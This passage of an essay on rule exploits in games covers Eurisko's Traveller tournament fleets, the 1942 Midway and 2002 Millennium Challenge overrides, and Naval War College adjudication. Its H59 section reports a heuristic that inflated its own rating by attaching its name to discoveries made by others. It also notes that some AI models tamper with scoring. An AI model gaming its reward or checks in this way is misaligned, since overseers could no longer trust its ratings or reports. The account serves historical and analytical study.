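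The lifeboat mattered because the rules let a fleet withdraw ships from the front line and repair them. If Eurisko was losing, Lenat could leave only the lifeboat, which nobody could hit, in front while he repaired the other ships, then bring them back and effectively restart the battle. Suppose each new battle gave him an independent 30 percent chance of winning. Over ten battles, he would have a 97 percent chance of winning at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and he needed to finish only the battle that went well.

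The lifeboat mattered only in the final, and even there Lenat did not have to use it. His opponent also had many heavily armoured ships, so numbers alone might not have decided the battle. But the opponent had no lifeboat and nothing that could hit one. When Lenat explained what he would do if he started to lose, the opponent made some calculations and surrendered.

### Why the designers' own model missed this

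The game's designers had also used a computer. According to Lenat, they built a detailed linear-programming model of the game, which convinced them that the best fleet had about 20 giant ships. Linear programming finds the best mix of things within a budget, assuming that each extra unit costs a fixed amount and brings a fixed benefit. If a ton of armour always adds the same protection, for example, the method can work out how to split the budget between armour and guns.

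Lenat doesn't explain where the model went wrong, but his examples suggest some likely reasons. The benefit of each extra crew member varies. When a shot hits the crew, the hundredth person adds nothing, but the next one saves ninety others. Extra ships also add strength disproportionately, since under Lanchester's law doubling their number quadruples a fleet's strength. The lifeboat is valuable only if the rest of the fleet can withdraw, repair and return, and a model that adds up guns and armour leaves out that sequence.

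Modellers also have to choose which features of a game to put in their equations, so they tend to leave out interactions they haven't thought of. Lenat's simulator applied the rules one after another, which produced interactions between them whether or not anyone had expected them. It still depended on Lenat having read and coded the rules correctly. The tournament independently checked this, since the other players would have objected to a fleet that worked only in his version of the game.

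Lenat thought that most human players missed the loopholes because they applied rules of thumb from real life and so arrived at the reasonable fleets that the designers expected. In a 2009 *New Yorker* interview, quoted in a game designer's blog post, *How David Beats Goliath*, he called any finite set of rules "a very incomplete approximation of reality" and said that the other entrants filled the gaps in the rules with realistic answers. Eurisko did not know enough about the world to do so. In 1983 he had joked that the program might have "arrived" when it first failed to win the tournament.

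### New rules and a new fleet

The organisers responded by closing particular loopholes. For 1982 they banned repairing damaged ships during a battle, which made the lifeboat almost worthless, and outlawed the fighters that could travel without a carrier. They also slowed down swaps between ships at the front and ships in the rear. Every fleet had to keep some ships in the rear to carry fuel, and Eurisko had used warships for this, which swapped places with damaged ships at the front. The rules had always allowed such swaps, but Lenat says that players had tried them only in desperation, near the end of a stalemate.

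The organisers also announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, Lenat told Johnson. He said that in 1981 a week would have been too short for the program to settle on a winning fleet. But by 1982 Eurisko had general heuristics about the game, and most of them still applied under the new rules. The heuristic about nearly extreme choices quickly led it to a ship with powerful weapons and practically no defence. Most of the new fleet was very fast and had no armour at all, the reverse of the year before. Players jeered again, and Lenat's opponent in the final again resigned without firing a shot.

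Each of the organisers' rule changes seems to have closed the loophole it targeted, and the 1981 fleet could not have won again. But Lenat judged that the changes had introduced more loopholes than they removed. Eurisko's method of finding loopholes still worked, and the experience of 1981 made the second search faster.

One of the new loopholes has become the best-known part of the story. Lenat's companion paper mentions a ship that, once damaged, fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the whole fleet's agility. If a fleet is only as agile as its least agile ship, and damage reduces one of ten ships from an agility of 6 to 1, the whole fleet drops to 1. Sinking the damaged ship restores the fleet to 6. A real admiral could leave the damaged ship behind instead of sinking it.

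Later accounts often merge the two tournaments. *How David Beats Goliath* describes a strategy of sending a thousand defenceless, immobile ships into battle and sinking them as soon as they were damaged. Lenat's papers do not support this. The limit in 1981 was 100 ships, and most of Eurisko's had heavy armour. Its 1982 ships were fast and had no armour. The tactic of sinking its own damaged ships was used under the 1982 rules, though Lenat's main paper does not mention it when describing that year's fleet.

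The ship may not have fought in the tournament at all. Another contributor to Pete's discussion says that the published rules have no rule for a ship destroying itself, and concludes that there must have been a special tournament rule or a referee's decision. The fleet listing might settle the question, but *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's attempt to check the story, found only the one for 1981. The hobbyist also found that the game had three national tournaments that year, with three winners and no play-off, so Lenat's claim to have become the top-ranked player in the United States needs some qualification.

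In 1982 Lenat was still looking forward to a third tournament, for which the organisers planned to abolish drop tanks. He later told Johnson that they had asked him to stay away and said they would discontinue the event if he entered and won again. He did not enter. If his account is right, the organisers gave up on rewriting the rules and turned to excluding him.

### Was it fair?

Lenat called the program's discoveries "unrealistic loopholes" and doubted that many of them applied to real naval design. He did not consider this a fault, because his goal was to win the tournament, not to learn about warfare. Any hundred-page model of the world would have flaws, and he had chosen the game partly because they would help him.

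Traveller players still disagree about this. One contributor to Pete's discussion says the organisers should never have admitted the 1981 fleet, because it met the requirement to jump between stars only by abusing drop tanks. Pete accepts the fleet as a fair design under the written rules, but thinks a referee should have forbidden the lifeboat and made the two finalists fight. A third contributor replies that a referee cannot appeal to realism in a game where ships never run out of missiles. Organisers who close a loophole for the sake of realism, without having announced that principle beforehand, invite accusations of bias.

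The third contributor has the better argument for a competition, since a ruling in the final would have changed the rules after Lenat had spent his budget. In a training game Pete's referee would be right, because players would learn nothing from the lifeboat except how the repair rule works. The organisers could also have changed the victory conditions. A contributor suggests requiring the surviving ships to secure objectives that demand particular abilities, in which case a fleet that could not move on after the battle might have lost.

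### H59

Lenat was less pleased when Eurisko exploited his own rules. The program rated its heuristics as well as its weapons, and it raised a heuristic's rating when that heuristic helped produce something valuable. One of the first heuristics Eurisko generated, H59, quickly reached a rating of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat examined it with some excitement but at first could not see what it was doing so well.

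H59 did no useful work. Eurisko kept a record, for each new idea, of the heuristics that had helped to discover it. If one heuristic produced a conjecture that the program rated at 900, H59 would find that conjecture just before the program shared out the credit and add its own name to the record. H59's rating then rose along with that of the heuristic that had done the work, so H59 appeared better as the rest of the program produced more good ideas.

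Johnson describes H59 as a heuristic that had, in effect, learned how to cheat. That description is natural but a little misleading, because H59 was a few lines of code with no intent to deceive. It was rated highly because the rating system did not distinguish between making a discovery and putting its name on one. In his 1982 paper, Lenat says nothing was "wrong" with its policy, except that in the long run it did not lead to better results.

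This kind of exploit was hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics could modify the program's own code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the system could not change. The wargame equivalent would be taking the score sheet from the players and giving it to the umpire.

Protected code stops a heuristic from tampering with the scoring, the way some AI models now do in their own environments, but it doesn't ensure that the scoring rewards the right things. The 1981 fleet won partly through features that would have been worthless in a real battle, without altering the tournament's rules or falsifying a result. Lenat would have needed a different fix for a heuristic that earned its rating without tampering but did something useless.

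Lenat treated the two kinds of exploit differently because the loopholes helped him win the tournament, as he wanted, while H59 only looked like the useful heuristics he wanted his program to discover.

### Asking somebody to break the game

Wargame publishers can find such flaws before a game goes on sale. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2002), an article on the military affairs site edited by the wargame designer James Dunnigan, divides players into four kinds. Some play to win, some want to study the history, and most play for company and relaxation. The fourth kind, the "cracker", treats a game as a mathematical system and looks for weaknesses. A cracker ultimately wants to find a flaw that makes the game unplayable for anyone who knows about it. The article recommends having one or two crackers test a new game so that designers can fix the flaws the crackers find.

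Lenat and Eurisko did a cracker's work, but in public and after the game was published. The designers' linear-programming model calculated the best fleet assuming the game worked as they understood it, whereas a cracker tests that assumption. A good cracker might have noticed the loophole in the crew rule by reading it and trying numbers on either side of 100. The lifeboat would have been harder to find, since Eurisko came across it by accident during thousands of battles.

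Someone still has to judge what a cracker finds. A cracker who tested Trillion Credit Squadron might have reported both the swarm of armoured ships and the crew of 101 as ways to beat a normal fleet. The designers would have had good reason to fix the crew rule. But the swarm was arguably sound tactics, and banning it would have protected their expectations about what a fleet should look like.

StrategyPage adds that the results of professional wargames can vary greatly with the kinds of player on each team, and that the people who run the games generally don't recognise this. When no cracker takes part, a plan may succeed only because nobody looked for the weakness in the rules that it depends on. A cracker's presence may also make a plan fail for reasons that have nothing to do with war.

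Testing also has to start again whenever the rules change. The organisers of the 1982 tournament settled the final rules about a week before play, which left little time for anyone to look for loopholes, but Lenat already had a program that could do it.

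## Midway 1942 and Millennium Challenge 2002: results overruled from above

The organisers of Lenat's tournaments let his victories stand and changed the rules for the next year. In a military game, a senior officer can change the result during play. He may outrank the umpire and may have helped to draw up the plan or theory being tested. Two famous overrides brought sunken aircraft carriers back into play, one in a Japanese game in 1942 and the other in an American exercise sixty years later. The officers had a reasonable argument for restoring the ships in both cases, although critics cite them as examples of vanity. The more serious mistakes were in what people concluded from the games.

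### The carrier that returned

In May 1942, a month before the Battle of Midway, the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet played through its plan to capture the atoll. Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, presided. American bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, and the umpire's dice gave them nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, so only the *Kaga* sank. The *Kaga* then reappeared in the next part of the game, which dealt with later operations in the South Pacific.

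The story comes from *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan* (1955), by the naval aviator Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, the umpire who had rolled the dice. Later writers have simplified it. In a magazine article about Millennium Challenge, the U.S. Naval Institute (2002) wrote that several carriers sank and that the umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending their superiors, whereas in the book Ugaki himself intervened.

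Historians treat Fuchida with caution. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, in *Shattered Sword* (2005), rejected his best-known claim about the battle, that the Japanese carriers were five minutes from launching a counter-attack when American dive-bombers hit them. Fuchida and Okumiya's account of the dice may still be true, but they wrote it years after the defeat, in a book that criticises the planners, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

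Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, defends Ugaki's override as perfectly justified, because the attackers were level-flying bombers, which had proved generally ineffective against ships. He compares the case to a student game in which a small Red force beat a larger Blue fleet through five lucky rolls in a row, each with a 20 percent chance of success. The chance of all five succeeding was about three in ten thousand (0.2⁵). Replaying the battle thousands of times on a computer would show how rare this result was, but most wargames are played only once, and every later decision then follows from the fluke. In the real battle, level bombers from Midway failed to hit a single carrier, which gives Ugaki's estimate some support.

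This defence fits the reduction from nine hits to three better than it fits the *Kaga*'s return. The staff presumably brought the ship back so they could rehearse the next operations with a full fleet. That was reasonable too, as long as nobody treated the *Kaga*'s presence in the South Pacific as evidence that it would survive Midway.

Rubel's main criticism concerns the planners' response when somebody asked what would happen if an American carrier force ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were raiding Midway. The planners seem to have ignored the question. Their plan depended on surprise, and there was no time to write another. Rubel thinks the question should at least have led them to search more widely north-east of Midway, where the American carriers were waiting a month later. Letting all nine hits stand would not have exposed this weakness, because the hits came from bombers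 based on the island.

### A free game with a fixed timetable

Millennium Challenge 2002, which Congress had ordered, ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. U.S. Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that worked on how the American services could fight together, organised it with the stated aim of assessing a theory called rapid decisive operations. Supporters of the theory hoped that better information and faster decisions would let American forces win quickly, with less mass.

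One part of the theory, operational net assessment, meant pooling intelligence about an enemy's forces, politics and economy so that planners could anticipate its reactions. Another, effects-based operations, meant choosing actions for their wider effects and using diplomatic and economic pressure as well as bombs.

The game was set in 2007, in the Persian Gulf, where a rogue general controlled half of a fragile country. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell commanded a Blue team of 350 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue general and led a Red team of 90. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had personally picked Van Riper. A week before the start, Kernan told reporters that the exercise was "free play" and that Red could win.

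Van Riper had reason to be suspicious. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which is based on interviews with most of the senior officials, describes an earlier game called Unified Vision 2001. In that game, Control (the White staff) told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles. Blue's commander had never known where they were, but Control assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then reported to Congress that the game had supported its theory. When Van Riper objected, he was promised that the next year's exercise would be honest and free.

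Kernan had promised a game that Red could win, but this was hard to deliver because Millennium Challenge also included live troops. Paratroopers and Marines had to practise forcing their way into enemy territory, and their movements had to match the simulated war. The services were already fighting in Afghanistan and could spare the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If Red defeated Blue's fleet before those 36 hours began, the live troops would have no simulated war to take part in.

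### The first strike

Van Riper explained his attack in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret report dated 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. The Pentagon declassified most of it in 2024. He wrote that Blue had given Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July, that Red had twice tried and failed to open talks, and that the United States had publicly adopted a policy of pre-emptive attack. Early on the 27th, he watched a second group of Blue amphibious ships enter the Gulf. He concluded that Blue meant to attack whatever he did, so he decided to strike first.

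Red fired missiles from launchers on land, from commercial ships and from aircraft that flew low and kept their radios off. According to Zenko, speedboats full of explosives attacked at the same time. The volume of fire overwhelmed Aegis, the radar and missile system that protects American fleets. Within five or ten minutes, Red had sunk 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

While preparing the attack, Red had limited what Blue could intercept by sending its most sensitive messages by courier and using lights to signal from control towers to aircraft. On 26 July, Red had flown a rehearsal over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Blue had not reacted.

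The dispute over the fleet's losses is almost entirely about missiles, although popular versions of the story concentrate on the small boats. In his report, Van Riper lists small boats among the weapons that had "minimal effects", along with the fishing fleet, pirates, mini-submarines and captured freighters, though he seems to have been summing up the whole exercise.

### Nineteen ships or four

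A retired naval officer assessed the missile damage to each ship. He had 30 years' experience in surface ships and had commanded a group that trained sailors in damage control and firefighting. He counted major warships and amphibious ships among the losses, but Control ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of either type.

Zenko puts the original losses at 19 ships, as does *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, an article by Jones, the journalist who requested the report's release. OODA Loop, a security news site, gives 16. Some of the disagreement may come from the word "sunk". A table in Van Riper's report separates ships that were destroyed from those merely out of action. Control rated several ships in the table as fully operational even though the expert had put them out of action.

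The expert later corrected his own count. The exercise ran on 42 simulation programs, which the services had built separately and the staff had linked together. When the staff examined the linked system after the strike, they found that Blue's defensive missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. The expert therefore removed every hit by an air-launched missile and assessed the fleet again. This took only one ship off his list, the cruiser *Antietam*, leaving 18 if he had started with 19.

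This correction was generous to Blue, because it assumed that Blue would have stopped every one of those missiles. The expert also treated the simulation artefact sensibly, by identifying the fault, removing the results that depended on it and checking how much was left.

Control arrived at its figure of four differently. Van Riper calls the number "re-engineered" and says control based it on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". By his account, control decided which ships Blue needed and left the rest sunk. Kernan told Zenko that he had little choice, since he had to carry out the landing. This explains why control brought the ships back, but it is no reason to think they would have survived.

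### Ships in the wrong place

At a Pentagon briefing on 17 September 2002, Kernan described two more artefacts that had helped Red, besides the faulty missile defence. The briefing was published as Kernan and Cash (2002), *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*. The other speaker, Major General Dean Cash, had been in charge of designing the experiment.

One of these faults put Blue's fleet too close to the shore. Real ships in the landing exercise had to stay in narrow training lanes, clear of commercial shipping, and the simulation copied their positions. When the real ships moved into their lanes, the simulated fleet jumped from beyond the horizon to within sight of Red's coast. Kernan said that nobody had anticipated this, and that Red attacked at about the time it happened. The Navy complained to him that it never fought that way.

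Distance gives a ship time to react. A missile flying just below the speed of sound crosses 30 kilometres in under two minutes but takes about eleven minutes to cross 200 kilometres, long enough for a crew to identify the attack, manoeuvre and fire more than once.

The other fault was that the Navy's model of its ships' self-defence systems assumed a war on the open sea. The simulated Gulf was full of peacetime airliners and merchant ships, and as soon as the staff turned the systems on, they began attacking civilians. The staff switched that part of the model off, which left the ships with less protection than real ones would have had. When a reporter asked Kernan whether this explained the losses to cruise missiles, he said it was possible but that he had not yet assessed it.

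The expert's recount did not deal with either problem. It showed that the faulty defence against air-launched missiles accounted for only one of the ships Blue lost. It could not show what would have happened to a fleet farther out with working self-defence systems. The staff could have tested this by moving the simulated ships back over the horizon, repairing the defences and running the strike again. Kernan said that one advantage of simulation was that you could stop, reset and repeat an event until you had enough data, but neither he nor Van Riper describes anyone doing so with the strike.

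It is therefore uncertain how much of the fleet Red would have sunk in a fair test. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a blog post that defends the reset, says that Van Riper had no basis for claiming victory under these conditions, but it acknowledges that the official report does not blame the loss on the ships' positions.

Cash drew a more useful lesson from the strike. Control could see both sides, so he knew the attack was coming, and he wondered why Blue's staff did not. Operational net assessment was supposed to warn them, but Cash told reporters that "obviously, it failed". Bell, who talked constantly with other commanders, had sensed the danger better than his staff. An intelligence summary of 15 July had reported that Red's aircraft seemed to be practising a simultaneous missile attack on a valuable ship. The lesson holds even though the simulation put the fleet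 in the wrong place, because Blue's staff missed the warning signs before Red fired anything.

### Advantages for Blue

Blue's artificial advantages began with its equipment. Red could have only weapons that its real counterpart could plausibly own in 2007, and Van Riper says his team had to document each one in detail. Blue had an airborne laser and other systems that the Pentagon did not expect to field until after 2007. It also had a ballistic missile interceptor whose first 50 rounds were due in 2008. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more interceptors than would have existed even if that first batch had arrived a year early. He warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's apparent success at missile defence.

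The schedule also favoured Blue. Control lacked the staff to run the full game around the clock, so it declared the twelve hours from nine at night "non-experimental", and Red could not start any significant attack in those hours. Control rewrote the night rules on 28 July and again on 29 July. Zenko says that neither side could attack at night, but the 29 July version, which Van Riper quotes, allows Blue to start fighting on land and forbids Red to do so. Such a rule is a serious disadvantage for a weaker force that would like to fight in the dark.

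Control also stopped Red from interfering with Blue's arrival. Van Riper had wanted to lay mines and have unidentified merchant ships fire on the fleet as it approached, but Control refused because it wanted Blue to start with its planned orders unchanged. Blue's ships therefore began the game inside the Gulf without having to fight their way in. This probably helped Red's first strike too, since the fleet was within reach from the opening day.

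These conditions do not cancel out. An excess of ballistic missile interceptors did not protect a ship whose cruise missile defences were switched off. The inshore fleet makes Red's first strike look more effective than it might have been, and the night rules and future weapons make Blue's later recovery look more impressive.

### Running Red from the control room

After the strike, control restored the fleet and the exercise continued. A reset like this need not favour either side for long. Blue could have gone back to sea knowing what Red could do, and Red could have tried something else. According to OODA Loop, Van Riper's team had begun preparing for another round.

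On 29 July, however, the exercise director, Brigadier General Jim Smith, began sending instructions about Red's forces directly to Red's chief of staff, who worked for Smith at Joint Forces Command outside the exercise. Van Riper discovered that morning that the chief of staff was giving the team different orders from his own. He told the team to follow the chief of staff, stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser.

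Control's reason was the timetable again. Blue had not yet weakened Red enough for the airborne and amphibious landings, and the live troops could not wait. According to messages that Van Riper reproduces, Red's air defences were to "illuminate and absorb expected BLUE strikes" in the first phase, which meant switching on their radars and letting Blue hit them. If that did not work, control would turn the remaining defences off. In another message, control promised to open a corridor through Red's defences for the Marines.

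Control went on to script larger events. On 5 August, Blue's planners found they could not assemble enough force to capture four disputed islands, so control had Red surrender two of them. Blue also failed to locate the rogue general in the simulation. Control supplied his location every day from 5 August until Blue's special forces killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

Van Riper saw three possible explanations for Blue's trouble with the islands. The designers might have made Red too strong, Blue's planning method might not have worked, or the simulation might have left Red with too many troops. Each would have called for a different remedy, and the experiment was supposed to investigate Blue's planning method. Once control had arranged the surrender, no one could tell which explanation was right.

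Officials gave three different reasons for not letting Van Riper use chemical weapons. On 29 July, he announced that he would use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland. Smith refused, saying that this did not fit the character the designers had created for the rogue general. Van Riper replied in his report that the character description he used clearly included such a response. When Red asked again on 1 August, control said that Blue's reply would involve information too secret for the exercise. In September, Kernan told reporters that real commanders would have waited for the gas to clear or landed elsewhere, but he had the aircraft for only 36 hours.

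Kernan's reason is the most convincing because it attributes the limit to the exercise rather than the enemy, and an analyst can use it to decide what to leave out of the conclusions. The argument about character is more troublesome. A designer may need to keep Red's commander in role, but if control can redefine the role whenever he does something inconvenient, Blue will only face the enemy it prepared for.

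### The case for continuing

Joint Forces Command later conceded much of Van Riper's complaint. In a 752-page report that became public about a decade after the exercise, the command wrote that it had gradually restricted Red until "the end state was scripted". It added that the scripting had ensured a Blue victory and that the rule changes might have given Blue an advantage. Zenko contrasts this with the summer of 2002, when the command's deputy head denied that anyone had rigged the exercise.

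Kernan's main defence was that Van Riper had treated an experiment as a contest. Thousands of troops were waiting to train, and stopping the war on its fourth day would have wasted their time and most of the money. The Naval Institute likewise wrote that the exercise would have ended immediately if the controllers had not reversed the disaster. The Naval Gazing post adds that an early Red victory followed by a reset is fairly common in large exercises.

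This is a persuasive defence of refloating the ships. If a fire drill ends in the first minute because everyone chose a blocked exit, it makes sense to point out the mistake and start again. It is a weaker defence of what came later, because the live troops needed a landing at a certain hour but did not need Red to lose the wider war. Control could have let the troops practise against a simplified enemy without dictating the outcome of the simulated campaign.

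The trouble arose partly because one simulation had to serve both the live exercise and the experiment. The live exercise fixed the date of the landing, and because the real and simulated forces were linked, the experiment had to use the same date. The link was also why the fleet had moved inshore. Kernan said afterwards that he would prefer to test concepts mainly in simulation, where no troops are kept waiting.

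### Did Red cheat?

Some defenders of the exercise go further and say Red sank the fleet by cheating. The most detailed accusations are in reader comments under Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), a blog post about the exercise. A commenter claims Van Riper moved units into missile range without warning, added units he did not have, and put destroyed ones back into play. In one alleged case, he said a missile boat was hiding in a fishing fleet that did not exist in the game. The blog's author asked for documents, but the comments contain none. The Naval Gazing post attributes a similar account to the naval analyst Stuart Slade and calls it plausible, though slightly less so than the alternatives.

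There are good reasons to doubt this. Van Riper did not operate the simulation. His chief of staff, a full-time employee of Joint Forces Command, was responsible for turning his orders into moves. Van Riper could have argued for a boat that did not exist, but other people would have had to enter it in the simulation. The commenter also says that control rejected all of his objections, which makes it hard to see how imaginary units could have sunk the fleet.

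Kernan and Cash had the most to gain from accusing Van Riper of cheating. At their briefing they blamed the ships' positions, the disabled defences and his misunderstanding of an experiment. Kernan called him "a pretty slick fellow" but did not accuse him of inventing forces.

Another popular claim is that the boats were too small to carry the missiles they fired. This may be true of some boats in the simulation, but Red also fired from the shore, aircraft and larger commercial ships, so the objection would not explain the whole result.

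An anonymous contributor to *Could I get the Straight Dope on the Millennium Challenge 2002?*, a forum discussion, suggests that the simulation may have let Red's motorcycle messengers deliver orders as fast as a radio would. If so, Red had the speed of radio without the risk that Blue would listen in. This would be the same kind of advantage that the NAVTAG officer got from his clock. None of the accounts gives the delay, if any, that the simulation applied. Fast couriers would have mattered less for a planned first strike than for the fighting afterwards, because Red could hand out the orders for the strike in advance.

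Even if Red benefited from artefacts, it may not have known about them. Van Riper says that filters on his team's workstations removed Blue's true positions and that he had no access to control's information. Kernan agreed that Van Riper had not wanted to know about the arrangements for the live exercise. A commander in that position would have seen an enemy fleet close to his coast just as an ultimatum ran out. Attacking it made sense for reasons that would also apply in a real war. The mistake in the fleet's position makes the count of sunken ships unreliable, but it does not make Red's decision an exploit.

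Van Riper was not a neutral witness. He thought the command's theories were dangerous and, according to Zenko, set out to win outright to expose them. Kernan also complained that Van Riper knew exactly when Blue would have to carry out certain operations. If Van Riper timed his threat to use gas by the aircraft booking, he used information a real general would not have had. His report is most reliable where he quotes control's messages or where Joint Forces Command later agreed with him.

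### What a reset game can show

A reset changes what a game's result is evidence of. Suppose, with invented figures, that Blue's fleet has a one in four chance of surviving Red's first strike, and that a surviving fleet has a four in five chance of landing its troops. The whole operation then has a one in five chance of success (1/4 × 4/5). If Red sinks the fleet and control refloats it, the rest of the game can still teach people about the landing, but it provides evidence only about the chance of landing if the fleet survives. An analyst who reports that four in five chance as Blue's chance of winning makes the plan look four times as likely to succeed as it is.

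Scripting the landing removes even that evidence, because if control tells the defenders to surrender or switch off their radars, the landing will succeed whether Blue's plan is good or bad. The troops may still get useful practice, and the planners may notice that they are short of transport.

Rubel makes a similar distinction for games in which umpires steer events towards a situation the sponsor needs and work backwards to explain how it came about. He thinks such games can reveal flaws in a plan or unexpected connections between events, but cannot show "who would win". His example is a Naval War College game in 2000, whose directors pressed the players acting as national leaders to decide quickly, which allowed Blue to attack first and win easily. The organisers concluded that fast, networked command was a great advantage. Rubel, who was watching, thought that conclusion was invalid because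 the political decisions had been unrealistically fast.

Some findings from Millennium Challenge are still valid despite its overrides. While flying across the country, Blue's commander tested a system for planning in the air and stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders, except for a break of about 15 minutes. The aircraft, the messages and the people reading them were real, although the enemy was imaginary. Rubel argues that analysts can treat this kind of evidence much like data from an experiment. It would be less useful for judging whether an enemy could jam the system.

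Claims about defeating Red's air defences are harder to accept. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who led the air component, as saying that stealth aircraft had "kick[ed] down the door" of the enemy's defences. If he meant the defences that control had ordered to reveal themselves and absorb Blue's strikes, the result is weak evidence for stealth. Judging his claim requires knowing which attacks took place before 29 July.

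Joint Forces Command's own conclusions were mixed. Kernan said in September that only two of the four main concepts, a permanent headquarters team and a group for coordinating with civilian agencies, were ready to go forward. He held back operational net assessment and effects-based operations for more work, but predicted that effects-based operations would become the nation's way of fighting. The trade magazine SIGNAL reported that the exercise had "tested and validated" new concepts, and the command described the exercise as its most realistic assessment to date.

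Van Riper, at the other extreme, argued that the command could credibly present Millennium Challenge only as a training exercise that had perhaps helped to develop some procedures. That underrates the discovery that Blue's staff had missed the coming attack. But he was right about the campaign after 29 July, because Blue was no longer fighting an enemy who could choose how to respond.

A more careful report would have listed the expert's losses beside control's, named the known faults, and marked which conclusions came from scripted events. It would also have needed Red's account of its decisions. A commenter on the Fabius Maximus post, who writes as a former member of the command's staff, says that analysts recorded the senior advisers' daily discussions almost word for word. He also says that the command deliberately kept Van Riper out of those discussions.

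Participants still learned from the sinking. Bell told Zenko that it had taught everyone a great lesson, and he set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands. Officials outside the exercise had less information. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked Kernan what the results meant for Iraq, which the United States invaded the following year. Van Riper had given six copies of his report to senior officers at the command and received no response. Jones asked for the report's release in 2013, and the National Security Archive (2024) announced that he had obtained it.

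## The adjudication cell at the US Naval War College

The controllers of Millennium Challenge knew they were overriding results, and some of their instructions survive in writing. Most umpires' decisions attract much less attention. In a large game, umpires may settle hundreds of small questions in an afternoon, such as whether a tanker aircraft arrived in time or a submarine went undetected, and the players base their next plans on the answers. In its major analytical games, the US Naval War College leaves most of these questions to a group of experts called the adjudication cell.

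About 40 wargamers compared adjudication methods at an online forum the College held in February 2022. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises the talks. Pete Pellegrino, a retired naval flight officer who leads adjudication at the College, distinguished the adjudication cell, which decides what the players' orders achieve, from two groups that people often confuse with it. Control runs the whole event and deals with the sponsor. The White cell plays the headquarters and units around the players, since players do not fill every level of command.

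### Two hours for 683 orders

In Pellegrino's example, the game Global 14B, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. The cell turned these into 214 items of feedback.

A typical College game lasts five days, but briefings take up most of the first day and presentations the last. A schedule of two moves a day allows about two hours of adjudication, normally in the middle of the day. The umpires can't run late without delaying the next move. One move a day would give them more time but might tire out both players and experts.

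Orders reach the cell through a program that works like email with maps. The umpires sort them by type of warfare and put them in time order, which can take a third of the available time. On a two-hour schedule, that would leave 80 minutes for 683 orders, which is about seven seconds each, or less than a minute and a half each if twelve umpires worked in parallel. The umpires therefore look for where Blue's and Red's plans meet and combine the orders into one coherent story. Pellegrino thinks people are good at this because they recognise patterns and can identify a plausible outcome.

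The same habit can hide an exploit. If a group of orders looks like an ordinary carrier strike, an umpire may not notice that one of them depends on a quirk in the rules. Because each item of feedback covers about three orders on average, the player may also never receive a separate ruling on that order.

Each side then gets a partial situation report. Pellegrino said players pick these reports apart and are usually unhappy with them. The umpires can see both sides' moves, while the players see a result that contradicts their experience and conclude that the umpires don't know their job. The umpires think the same of the players. Pellegrino calls this "SME-on-SME violence" (SME stands for subject matter expert).

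He doubts that either group has as much relevant experience as it thinks. Naval officers have practised in peacetime, according to theories about war, and he is not sure that anyone could tell him how to repel twenty bombers at sea. Like Raymond in 1881, he regards expert judgement as a set of rules that the expert carries in his head, and these rules vary greatly between experts.

### Twenty fishing boats

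An invented exploit shows how the forum's methods differ. Suppose the rules give any vessel a 10 percent chance per move of spotting an aircraft carrier in its area. Red sends twenty fishing boats to one area and asks for twenty separate rolls. The chance that at least one boat spots the carrier is then 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). But if fog hides the carrier from one boat, it will probably hide it from the others too, so the real chance may be little more than 10 percent. Sending fishing boats to look for a carrier is reasonable, but the 88 percent is an artefact of treating the twenty rolls as independent.

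Several speakers called intelligence and surveillance the hardest thing to adjudicate, so a gap of this kind is quite likely. An expert in Pellegrino's cell would probably ask whether fishing boats could find a carrier in that weather instead of rolling twenty times, and this would remove the exploit. But he might also dismiss fishing boats as scouts because he had never seen a navy use them, and so reject the sound part of the idea along with the exploit.

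The College's two Halsey groups, which study near-future wars in the Pacific and the Middle East, use semi-rigid adjudication. Their tables draw on exercises, weapons tests, intelligence and earlier student games. Most are spreadsheets that every team can open. Red could easily find the weakness in the spotting table, but so could Blue, who would have a strong reason to point it out. The groups also play the same two or three scenarios repeatedly to learn what works best for each side, so they would see that the fishing boats always succeed. But Craig Koerner, who described the programme, said that its students look for recurring patterns of success, and a flaw in the tables produces those as reliably as a good tactic does. If nobody asks why the boats succeed, the trick could become recommended practice for Red, and might even be written into the next edition of the tables.

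Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, the research organisation that co-wrote *Wargame Pathologies*, recommended open debate, in which experts argue in front of everyone about what a move would achieve until they agree on a plausible result. Red would have to explain why twenty boats see so much more than one, and anyone who had served at sea could mention fog. This is probably the best of the four methods for exposing the trick, provided the right expert is in the room. But Sepinsky expects experts to compromise, and a compromise can reward an exploit. If Red argues for 88 percent, Blue argues for 10 and they settle on 49, Red still gets almost five times the chance it deserved.

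Navy Warfare Development Command, which prepares tactics and doctrine for the fleet, has run games by email since 2012. Players have two weeks to write a move, and the staff have two weeks to adjudicate it. Will Startin, the games' designer, said that the staff read the orders to work out what the commander intends, and ask if they are unsure. They may then use experts' knowledge of doctrine to adjust what the subordinate forces do. The staff would take Red's order to mean "find the carrier" and might spread the boats over a sensible search area, so Red would get no benefit from the faulty table.

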